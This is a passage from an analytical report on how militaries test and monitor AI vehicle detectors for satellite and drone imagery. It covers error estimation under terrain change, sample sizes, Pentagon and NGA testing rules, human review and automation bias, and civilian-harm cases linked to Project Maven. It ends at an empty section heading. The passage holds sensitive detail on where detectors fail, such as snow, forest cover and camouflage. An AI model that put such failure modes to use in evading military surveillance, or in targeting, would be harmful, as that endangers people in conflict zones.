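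The improvement depends on targets being as common as before. If their share had actually risen to 60%, the detector could be right 95% of the time while the method still gave an error rate of 41%. A constant share may be a reasonable assumption at sea over a few days, but it is certain to be wrong in a satellite search that moves from a crowded depot to open farmland.

Developers can also train two models separately, run both on the new images and treat frequent disagreement as a sign of errors. But two models trained on the same images with the same design are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If both label every haystack in a valley as a truck, they agree, and the estimated error rate stays low.

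These methods estimate how often a model gives the right label. An object detector also has to put its boxes in the right places. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) proposed checking how far the boxes move when the software randomly switches off some of the network's internal features, since stable boxes suggest higher accuracy.

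In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimate a detector's accuracy from the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression normally deletes. Where many of these boxes have high confidence, the detector has probably found a real object. Where a low-confidence box survives and the deleted ones closely match its position, the detector has probably marked a spot with no object. The team scored both patterns and fitted a formula that converts the scores into average precision (AP), using labelled collections of street photographs and copies altered by blur, fog, snow and other effects. They tested the formula on a collection left out of the fitting.

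For cars, the formula's estimates of AP were typically off by 4.6 points, averaged over four detectors and two ways of altering the photographs, compared with 6.9 points for box stability and 9.3 for average confidence. Yoo and colleagues report AP50 for only one of the detectors, where the error was 10 points, compared with 19 to 25 for the other methods. An estimate that accurate would probably reveal a loss as large as the one between Utah and New Zealand, which was at least 25.7 points, but it could easily miss a loss of 10. Nobody has shown that the formula works on satellite images, where a truck is a few pixels wide and most tiles are empty. Fitting it would also require labelled images from many regions.

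### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible labels that is supposed to contain the correct label with a stated probability, called the coverage. It does not estimate accuracy. For 90% coverage, the basic method works as follows.

1. Take labelled images that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each image, subtract the model's confidence in the correct label from 1. A high result means that the model did badly on that image.
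3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new image, return every label with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

If the model gives a new image 0.55 for "truck", 0.35 for "bus" and 0.10 for "shed", the set is truck and bus. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the cut-off is based on the model's results. But it holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the 99 images used to set the cut-off. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports tests on artificially blurred images. Without correction, coverage fell from 82% under mild motion blur to 27% under severe blur, compared with about 90% for an optimal correction.

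In *Multi-source conformal prediction*, Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) use labelled images from several regions to try to keep the coverage close to its target. Their method adds a little random noise to the features of a new image and looks for the region whose training images are most similar to the result. It then sets the cut-off from that region's labelled images, giving the most weight to those nearest the new one. A landscape that is rare in one region's data may be common in another's, so the method can benefit from differences between regions.

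The test used FMoW images from 2016, divided into five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. The sets contained the correct label 88.6% of the time, against a target of 90%. Coverage was close to the target or above it in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe, where the sets were also larger.

The sets had a median size of about seven labels out of 62. Narrowing a site to seven possible labels may not give an analyst enough information to act on. Larger sets can warn the analyst that the model has low confidence about an image, but they give no warning when it assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

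As in the FMoW benchmark described earlier, every test region was also in the training data, so the result is weak evidence about new terrain. Hore and colleagues assume that images with the same features have the same mix of correct labels everywhere, and that the new images resemble some already collected from at least one region. Their lower bound on coverage subtracts a penalty for how often a new image is of a kind that every region has few examples of. For a first deployment to a snow-covered forest, that penalty could be large, which would make the guaranteed coverage very low.

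Coverage can be high even when a program misses every rare target. If one patch in 50,000 contains a vehicle, a program that always returns only the label "empty" has a coverage of 99.998%. A useful guarantee for a search would have to apply separately to the patches with vehicles, and developers would need labelled vehicles from similar terrain to set the cut-off.

### Alarms without errors, and errors without alarms

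Shift tests and confidence scores can both mislead, but in different circumstances. The table shows what would probably happen in four hypothetical cases.

| What changes | Shift test on tiles | Average confidence | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe crops change the colour of fields, but trucks on roads look the same | Alarm | Stays high | Little or none |
| Snow covers parked trucks | Alarm | May stay high for the trucks still detected | Recall falls |
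| Vehicles become 100 times rarer | Probably no alarm | May fall somewhat | Precision falls sharply |
| Farmers start to use the same truck as the army | No alarm | Stays high | Precision falls |

The cases in the first two rows would look the same to a user who monitored both signals, although the detector is working normally in one and missing vehicles in the other. An analyst would have to look at the images to tell them apart.

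The last row follows from arithmetic. Suppose a scene of 1,500 tiles contains five army trucks, each in its own tile, and the detector correctly marks all five. The next month, 15 farm trucks of the same model appear in 15 other tiles. The detector marks those too, and its precision as a detector of military vehicles falls from 100% to 25%. Only 1% of the tiles have changed, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could find a gap of at most 1 percentage point, well below the 3.5 points needed for an alarm. Running the test only on the detector's boxes would make it more sensitive to rare objects, but it would not help here because the farm trucks look just like the army trucks.

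## How militaries test these systems

None of these monitoring methods can replace a test on images with known contents. To measure recall in snow-covered forest, testers need images of that terrain in which they know where the vehicles are, either because someone parked them there and recorded their positions or because people labelled the images by hand.

Several American organisations run such tests or set rules for them. They publish a fair amount about their procedures but very little about error rates in particular landscapes.

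### Who tests a detector

| Tester | Stage | What it checks or provides |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before delivery | The model's detections on labelled images |
| NGA | Before wider use | How the developer built and tested the model |
| MORSE Corporation, a contractor | At each software update | The Maven Smart System (details not public) |
| Pentagon's AI office | Throughout | Guidance and software for other people's tests |
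| Operational testers | Before and after fielding | Whole systems, in realistic conditions |
| Using command | Exercises and operations | Detections in the field |

The developer's test is the most likely to measure recall and precision directly, but the company wants a good score and may not have the right images. Pierson writes that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt. The same rules would also keep developers from testing on that data.

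Operational testers try out a complete system with the people who will use it. The Pentagon's independent office for this work approves test plans only for major programmes and others under its oversight. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, which probably leaves more of the testing to the services and agencies that want to field the systems.

The Pentagon's AI office has two roles that may conflict. It issues guidance on testing AI in weapon systems, and it now runs the Maven Smart System.

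The office also publishes free software for testing image models through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme. One tool alters test images to imitate a different sensor or worse conditions, for example by adding blur or coarser pixels. Another compares sets of images to find gaps or shifts in the data. Testers can use such tools to find out with little effort that a detector will fail on hazy images. They still need images of the new terrain, because the tools cannot add a region's farm buildings or parking habits to pictures taken somewhere else.

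Exercises can provide these, because the organisers know where their own vehicles are. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) describes several exercises that used GAMBLER, an NGA system for building and running detectors in the field. The locations covered a good range of terrain, including Germany, the Philippines and the Army's desert training centre in California. However, the images seem to have come mainly from drones, and the vehicles in such exercises are mostly American or allied.

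Whitworth, then NGA's director, gave no recall or false-alarm figures from these exercises. In the speech, he said "We all want a report card" and then cited an 80% improvement in how fast Maven's models process images. Markham told Congress in 2026 that NGA Maven had cut the time needed to detect objects by up to 80% in some cases, but also gave no error rate.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's best-known rule on testing is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, so it probably does not apply to most searches of satellite images. Software that marks trucks for an analyst is not a weapon, but the same detector would fall under the directive if a manufacturer built it into a missile that selects its own targets.

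The Maven Smart System is harder to classify because it sends detections to the units that fire. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out potential targets to an operator. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* expresses doubt that the existing categories are fine-grained enough for platforms that use AI in new ways.

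The directive covers changes of terrain for the weapons it applies to. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as expected in realistic operational environments, against an enemy who adapts. Once a system is in use, the services must monitor whether a change in its environment calls for more testing. An autonomous weapon that senior officials have already approved needs a new review if it is intended for a substantially different environment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review.

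Under these rules, moving a weapon's detector from Afghanistan to Ukraine would almost certainly require new tests. But the directive does not specify how large a difference is "substantial" or set a maximum error rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. Paul Scharre calls the new phrase "a softer requirement" in an annotated copy from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The new phrase is also more realistic, since no test of limited size can ensure anything about future errors, but it sets no clear standard until someone decides how much confidence is sufficient.

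The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, probably matter more for satellite searches than rules that cover only weapons. They call for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses" throughout a system's life. The testing required depends on how narrowly officials define the use. If it is "finding trucks in satellite images", a good result in the desert may be enough, but "finding trucks in satellite images of snow-covered forest" would require a test in snow.

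On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The update was still pending in July, so the 2023 wording may have changed since then.

### NGA's accreditation scheme

NGA has its own scheme for image models, whether or not they are part of a weapon. It is called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. NGA (2024) said at its launch that accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's model development and test procedures.

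Such an evaluation does not produce an error rate for a given theatre of war. Suppose a company carefully tests its detector and honestly reports a recall of 85% in desert and 35% in snow. The company might well deserve accreditation because its methods are sound, but a unit in a snowy country would still need to know about the 35% recall.

Whitworth linked the accreditation pilot to positive identification, which means establishing that an object is what it appears to be. He told reporters that errors in identification can lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. NGA planned to judge models by their maturity (Federal News Network, 2024).

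By May 2025, almost nine months after AGAIM's launch, NGA had accredited two models, one of which NGA Maven used. Whitworth said the agency had developed criteria for a model card but did not list them. A model card is a short document that usually describes a model's purpose, training data and measured performance. If NGA's card requires results for each kind of terrain, AGAIM would be far more useful to a military user than its launch announcement suggests.

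In 2026 NGA opened its accreditation scheme to more companies. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process for validating commercial algorithms and reports that firms with accredited models could have an advantage in winning contracts. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* gives 21 July as the campaign's end date. Both articles appeared in May, before the campaign ended, so neither reports how many models passed.

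A 90-day process is hard to apply to models that change every few days. According to Whitworth, soldiers can use GAMBLER to train a new model in "hours or days, instead of months". Retraining can considerably change the errors a model makes, but Whitworth did not say whether a retrained model keeps its accreditation.

### Other countries

NATO and Britain have published rules for testing military AI, but the rules contain no error rates. NATO's 2021 principles are worded much like the Pentagon's and call for testing within well-defined uses. Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its requirements in November 2024 in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Neither document would help a NATO officer judge how well the alliance's version of the Maven Smart System works in conditions such as a Finnish winter.

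The best-known Israeli accuracy figure is for Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants, not a satellite-image system. In 2024 intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender was right about 90% of the time in a check of several hundred cases. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account of the system.

Pierson gives no error rates for the Chinese systems that monitor the South China Sea. Pierson writes that China deploys such systems faster than the United States but gives up some transparency to do so. Any public results from Chinese military tests would be hard for outsiders to verify.

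### The labels used in a test

The accuracy of a test depends on the accuracy of its image labels. In September 2024, NGA invited bids for Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years (NGA, 2024). A year later, NGA awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, according to the agency's *Contract Announcements*. The $708 million is a maximum and covers several programmes, so it does not show how much NGA will spend on labels for testing.

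*Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence says its labels meet a 95% accuracy standard and that it has hired Seekr to supply AI agents that speed up labelling and quality checks. Developers can often train a good model on labels with a few errors, but when labels are used to test a model, even a 5% error rate can distort the score. If labellers overlook 50 of 1,000 vehicles and a perfect detector finds all 1,000, the test will count 50 correct detections as false alarms.

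Label errors distort test results more when the labellers and the detector miss the same vehicles. Suppose 100 trucks stand under trees. The labellers miss the 20 hardest to see, and the detector misses the same 20 but finds 72 of the other 80. The measured recall is 90%, but the true recall is 72%. Using AI agents as labellers could make this more likely if they learned from images similar to the detector's and have similar weaknesses. Labels that are 95% accurate on average could also be much less accurate in forest or snow.

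Testers can avoid the problem by parking the vehicles themselves, as in the Swedish radar trial with 25 military vehicles. But parking vehicles in every kind of terrain is expensive, so these tests tend to be small.

### How many vehicles a test needs

Suppose testers park 50 vehicles in a forest and the detector finds 40. Its measured recall is 80%, but a repeat of the test would probably give a slightly different figure. A simple formula for the uncertainty is

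margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured recall and n is the number of known vehicles. If the formula works well, the true recall lies within this margin of the measured one in about 95 out of 100 tests. For 40 vehicles out of 50, the margin is 11 percentage points. For 8 out of 10, it is 25 points.

The formula works badly for small tests. If the detector finds 8 of 10 vehicles, the formula puts the upper limit at 105%, which is impossible. If the detector finds all ten, the margin is zero, even though ten vehicles are too few to show that it never misses.

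An exact calculation avoids both problems. It rules out any true recall that would make the test result very unlikely. For example, if a detector finds eight of ten vehicles in a test, the lower limit for its true recall is 44%, because a detector with that recall would find eight or more only about 2.5% of the time.

| Vehicles found | Measured recall | Simple margin | Exact 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
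| 8 of 10 | 80% | ±25 points | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | ±0 points | 69% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | ±11 points | 66% to 90% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | ±6 points | 74% to 85% |

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's recall is at least 90%, a test must include at least 29 vehicles, even if the detector finds every one. Showing with the same confidence that recall is at least 95% takes at least 59 vehicles.

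Even these ranges are too narrow if the vehicles appear together in a few images, because a shadow or a poor viewing angle can hide many of them at once. In the Swedish trial, a single radar pass missed ten of the 25 vehicles. Suppose 50 vehicles appear in five images, ten in each, and results within an image have a correlation of 0.3. The 50 vehicles then provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones, since 50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 13.5. The simple margin for a recall of 80% grows from 11 percentage points to 21.

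Comparing two terrains takes even more vehicles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 60%, testers need about 80 independent vehicles in each terrain. For a fall from 80% to 70%, they need about 290 in each.

Testing four landscapes in two seasons with two sensors makes 16 combinations. Using 80 different vehicles for each would require 1,280, but testers can reuse vehicles. If 80 vehicles stay in a forest from October to January, optical and radar satellites can both image them before and after it snows.

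False alarms are easier to measure, because testers can use land known to contain no targets. The area must be large if the targets are rare. In the earlier launcher example, a precision of 50% allowed only nine false alarms in 10,000 square kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a detector stays within that limit, testers would have to run it over about 3,300 square kilometres of launcher-free land without a single false alarm. A military could do this in peacetime, using images of the region where it expects to search.

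### What a useful test report contains

The table is part of an invented report on one vehicle detector.

| Landscape and season | Sensor | Vehicles found | Recall (95% range) | False alarms per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, summer | Optical | 180 of 200 | 90% (85% to 94%) | 0.6 |
| Farmland, summer | Optical | 42 of 50 | 84% (71% to 93%) | 1.9 |
| Forest, summer | Optical | 24 of 50 | 48% (34% to 63%) | 0.8 |
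| Forest, snow | Optical | 8 of 20 | 40% (19% to 64%) | 0.3 |
| Forest, snow | Radar | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown |

The detector found 254 of 320 vehicles overall, or 79%, mainly because the testers put so many of the vehicles in the desert. A commander who saw only the overall figure would expect the detector to find about four in five vehicles in a snowy forest, where it found two in five.

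The snow result is also very uncertain. Recalls of 19% and 64% are both consistent with it, and a commander might reasonably rely on the detector at 64% but not at 19%. Without the last row, a user might assume that the optical results apply to radar.

To interpret the test results, a user has to know the model version, the confidence threshold, the pixel size, the types of vehicle and whether crews had tried to hide them. The test report should also state whether developers used images of the test regions to train the model or set the threshold. For false alarms, it should give the area searched and the kind of land.

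A report with results for each terrain would also make it easier to decide when to switch a detector off. Pierson notes that the military has little doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty. With these results, a command could, for instance, require a full manual search wherever recall might be below 50%.

### How fast to field

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda that set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI. One of them, the AI strategy, describes testing and certification as possible obstacles to rapid fielding and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. A new NGA office also aims to bring commercial technology into use within weeks or days, with computer vision among its first priorities, according to SpaceNews' *National Geospatial-Intelligence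 Agency to open programs to more vendors*.

Critics fear that testing will suffer. In a letter to Hegseth about the update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of risks to American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes "growing unease" in the Senate over the administration's changes to military AI policy. A Senate committee approved detailed rules, while the House version left more to the Pentagon.

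This criticism is mostly about autonomous weapons, where a false detection could lead directly to an attack. In a satellite search, people can still reject false alarms but never get to review the vehicles the system missed.

Pierson believes that slow adoption is the greater danger. Analysts cannot look through all the imagery, and a vehicle in an image nobody examines is missed just as one that a detector overlooks is. Pierson also objects that approval processes freeze models while enemies change their equipment and camouflage, and that AI often has to meet a higher standard than human analysts do. Pierson proposes authorising a model together with its future updates, and building retraining and performance monitoring into the approval.

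The argument against freezing models is strong. Suppose a detector's recall in a new region is 30%, and two days of retraining would raise it to 60%. If the new version then needs a 90-day approval, units will have to use the worse one in the meantime. Retraining brought Maven's detection scores back up in Ukraine, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

The evidence is weaker for Pierson's claim that models already outperform people. In the search for Chinese missile sites, software let untrained people match more experienced searchers in a small fraction of the time. But in the 18th Airborne Corps's comparison, soldiers were much better than Maven at identifying tanks. Maven has probably improved since then, though nobody has published a new comparison.

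Pierson wants to keep the testing standard the same but meet it faster. The proposal includes shared facilities for labelling, retraining and validating models across different sensors, with plenty of difficult cases and harmless look-alikes. Pierson's suggestion that the military should judge new systems in operations "rather than abstract performance metrics" is harder to accept, because operations give a poor estimate of recall.

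The military could avoid much of the conflict between speed and testing by preparing its test images before a crisis. Collecting and labelling the images is slow, but running a detector on a few thousand of them takes little time, so developers could check every update on desert, forest, farmland and snow before releasing it. They would need to test on all four each time, since a network retrained on one landscape can get worse on others.

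Developers would also have to limit how often they use the same test images. Suppose they train 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 70%, and test them on the same 50 vehicles in snow. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will score about 82% on average, by luck. Versions of one model usually share many mistakes, so the exaggeration is smaller. Still, if developers choose the version with the highest score, they need a second set of vehicles to estimate its true recall. An independent tester could keep that second set secret from them.

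## Wrong detections in the targeting process

Even a well-tested detector makes some errors, and the harm they cause depends on how people use its output. Several steps separate a detection in a satellite image from an air strike, and they vary between commands and between planned and urgent attacks. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the American process for planned air attacks, which takes 72 hours and includes developing and nominating targets, choosing weapons, and writing the orders for aircraft.

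### From detection to strike

A detector trained on desert images might mark a combine harvester in a wheat field as a missile launcher. An analyst then checks the image and may recognise the harvester. If not, analysts compare the detection with other intelligence, such as intercepted radio signals, radar images or reports from people nearby. A lack of military radio signals would not rule out a launcher, because its crew may be keeping its radios off.

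Staff then formally propose the supposed launcher as a target, a step called nomination. Intelligence staff may check the accuracy of the information behind the nomination, but this check, known as target vetting, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Lawyers and planners consider whether the object is a lawful target and estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, lists these estimates among the tasks that the Maven Smart System's tools support. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, the crew may get a last look at the place before attacking, and analysts later assess what the weapon hit.

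Now suppose the detector also misses two farm workers beside the harvester and a real launcher under nearby trees. Nobody has a position or a file for the launcher, so no later step deals with it. Planners will leave the workers out of the estimate of civilian harm unless another source reveals them.

| Step | What can expose the false detection | What can expose a missed launcher or civilian |
|---|---|---|
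| Analyst review | A close look at the marked spot | A search of the unmarked parts of the image |
| Other intelligence | A sharper image, or reports of farm work | A separate source that happens to cover the place |
| Nomination and vetting | Doubts about the evidence in the file | Very little, because there is no file |
| Legal and civilian-harm checks | Signs that the object is civilian | Local knowledge, such as when people work in the fields |
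| Approval | A commander's request for more evidence | A request for a new search of the area |
| Strike | Live video of the harvester | Live video of the workers, if the camera and the crew pick them out |
| Assessment | Wreckage of a harvester | Reports from residents, or a later launch |

Additional checks can remove almost all of a detector's false alarms, but they cannot recover the objects it missed. Suppose a detector raises 100 false alarms and finds 60 of 100 real launchers. Each later check rejects half of the remaining false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the remaining real launchers. After three checks, about 12 false alarms and 51 launchers are left. A fourth check would reduce these numbers to about 6 and 49. Finding the 40 launchers that the detector missed would require searching the area again.

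The calculation also assumes that errors in the checks are independent, which is unlikely if all three reviewers look at the same blurred picture. Old records can create a similar problem. If someone entered a "launcher" in a database because of an earlier false detection, a new detection at the same place will seem to confirm the record, even though the same software made the same mistake both times.

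Delay can turn a correct detection into a wrong one. If a satellite photographs an army truck on Monday and the aircraft arrives on Thursday, a bus may be parked where the truck was. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think decision-support tools could greatly shorten the 72-hour cycle. That would leave less time for the scene to change, but also less time for people to question the target.

Human targeting processes have also failed without Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The Kunduz attack killed 42 staff and patients, according to *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024).

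### Errors that appear after the strike

Assessment is the last step at which the military can discover a mistake, and it can easily overlook civilians. On 1 April 2018, an American air strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. US Africa Command announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). The military had missed them both before the strike and in its first count afterwards. A Pentagon investigation found that staff had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). Reporters have not linked the strike to AI.

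Official counts of civilian casualties can stay low even when the military receives allegations. In the first half of 2019, Africa Command recorded seven reports of attacks in Somalia that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. It acknowledged no civilian casualties there that year, according to The Intercept (2020). In 2025, the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

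Other official findings have come more than a year after the attacks they cover. In an August 2026 report, the Pentagon accepted that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes. A developer who waited for such findings before correcting a detector would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

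### Human review

American commanders present human judgement as the main safeguard. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote a post by Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the 2026 campaign against Iran: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But the person deciding can stop only the errors they are able to notice in the time available.

In Manson's book on Maven, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus cites the remark as evidence that Maven's detections allow people to play a smaller part in targeting. The remark does not show that the officer accepted wrong detections. A second or two per image may have been enough if the images showed tanks in an open field, but not if they showed vague shapes under trees.

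*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) cites an Israeli intelligence officer's account of Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. The officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". No one could properly check in 20 seconds whether a person belongs to an armed group, which is a different task from checking whether a box in an image contains a truck.

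Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too readily. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that it could turn the approval of targets into "a mere formality", as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Tech Brew describes a related concern that people lose some of their own skill at analysis if they leave it to an algorithm for long enough.

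These accounts make it plausible that reviewers defer to the AI, but they do not show how often, because none gives the number of wrong detections that reviewers accepted. Reviewers' decisions were measured in the search for missile sites in south-eastern China, although those reviewers were neither soldiers nor trained analysts. At 1.2 seconds per candidate, they rejected nearly all of the false ones, which made up more than 99% of the list, but they also rejected some real sites. Fast review therefore does not have to mean automatic approval.

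The reviewers in that test had good reason to be sceptical. Deferring to software is probably more dangerous when it has been reliable for months and is then used on new terrain. For example, an analyst who receives 200 detections a shift might check a random 40 carefully and accept the other 160.

| | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the detector | 95% | 50% |
| Wrong detections | 10 | 100 |
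| Wrong detections found in the 40 careful checks | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong detections accepted | 8 | 80 |

The analyst now accepts ten times as many wrong detections. But the careful checks reveal the problem, because half of the detections in the sample are wrong. An analyst who accepted every detection would not notice the problem. These checks still provide no information about missed vehicles.

Time pressure makes careful checks harder. According to Airwars, Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If a team of 20 divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The 18th Airborne Corps has used a team of that size for targeting work that took about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison is strong evidence of saved labour, but it does not include how many errors either team made.

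Developers have also relied on reviewers to improve the software. Jack Shanahan, the general who led Maven in 2017, said that the place where the team first used the software differed from the training videos, for example in having more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. He wanted the team to refine the software during the first five days, and Government Executive reported that analysts would correct the software's mistakes.

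Retraining a model on analysts' corrections works better for drone video, which analysts were already watching, than for satellite searches, where they look mainly at the places the model has marked. Their corrections in a satellite search are mostly rejected false alarms, and a model retrained only on those may learn to raise fewer alarms without learning to find the vehicles it missed. Developers also need someone to search a random sample of unmarked tiles.

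An experiment could directly measure how much analysts defer to the detector. Testers would show one group of analysts images with the detector's marks, including some wrong ones, such as a harvester marked as a launcher, and a similar group the same images without marks. If the first group mistook harvesters for launchers more often, the marks had misled them. If it also found fewer of the launchers that the detector had missed, the marks had drawn attention away from the rest of the image.

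### The argument that detection software saves lives

Supporters of Maven argue that civilians die because people overlook things that software would notice. Their most persuasive example is a shepherd whom an analyst took 40 seconds to notice before a drone strike. Maven later found the shepherd in under a second. If the software had been running live, the crew might have had time to call off the strike.

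A false alarm does much less harm when a detector is checking for civilians than when it is searching for targets. If the software mistakes a bush for a person, the crew looks again and perhaps delays the attack. Users can therefore set a low confidence threshold and accept many false alarms so that they miss fewer civilians. The same model could run with a high threshold when it searches for vehicles to attack.

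The argument is weaker in new terrain, however. A detector that recognises a shepherd on bare ground may miss one under trees, and a crew that has learned to rely on it could take an unmarked screen to mean that nobody is there. Also, the shepherd appeared in drone video, and a satellite-based detector could not have given the same warning because a person is too small to detect reliably in commercial satellite images.

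An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for an American charity, according to Hathaway and Khan. Maven was not involved. One Maven team member wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video, Kraus reports. A detector might have alerted the crew to people it had overlooked, but the label "person" would not have shown that someone worked for a charity. A better detector could therefore have removed only one possible cause of the mistake.

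In the 18th Airborne Corps's comparison, soldiers identified tanks correctly more often than Maven did. Another team member, who had witnessed an American attack on friendly forces in 2011, told Manson that "The machine can't be worse than a human", but the published figures do not support such a general claim.

A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because software can detect civilians and warning signs that people miss. But Kraus adds that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places with civilians, so the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

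If better detection cut civilian deaths per strike by a third but the number of strikes doubled, total deaths would still rise by a third. Supporters who say the technology reduces harm per strike and critics who say it increases harm over the whole war could therefore both be right.

### Syria and Somalia

No public evidence establishes that a detection error in terrain the AI was not trained on caused a strike on civilians. Such a strike could still have occurred, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

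The clearest public link between a Maven detection and a deadly attack comes from Syria. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was travelling home from work at an olive press with two friends. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

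According to the published account, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. The apparent mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat, and a box on a screen gives little information about whether they were one. The case shows that a correct detection can expose civilians to an attack they might otherwise have escaped. It is not evidence of an error caused by new terrain.

There is more data for Somalia, but its link to the software is weaker. Airwars compared alleged American strikes there in the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures from The Intercept. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

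| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

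Chance could explain the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about 9) to one in five of the later ones (about 31). The increase is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Deaths per strike are even less stable, since a single strike can kill many people.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, even without any software.

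Maven's first users in Somalia soon stopped using it for a time, so the software at that base probably had no influence on strikes during part of the "after" period.

Even if Maven contributed to the deaths, Somalia would be a poor test of its accuracy in new terrain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Manson's book gives accuracies below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, for early models in new terrain, but Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept does not apply these figures to Somalia.

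Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the Somali data, which also do not show that Maven increased harm. Palantir disputes the criticism and told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

### The school in Minab

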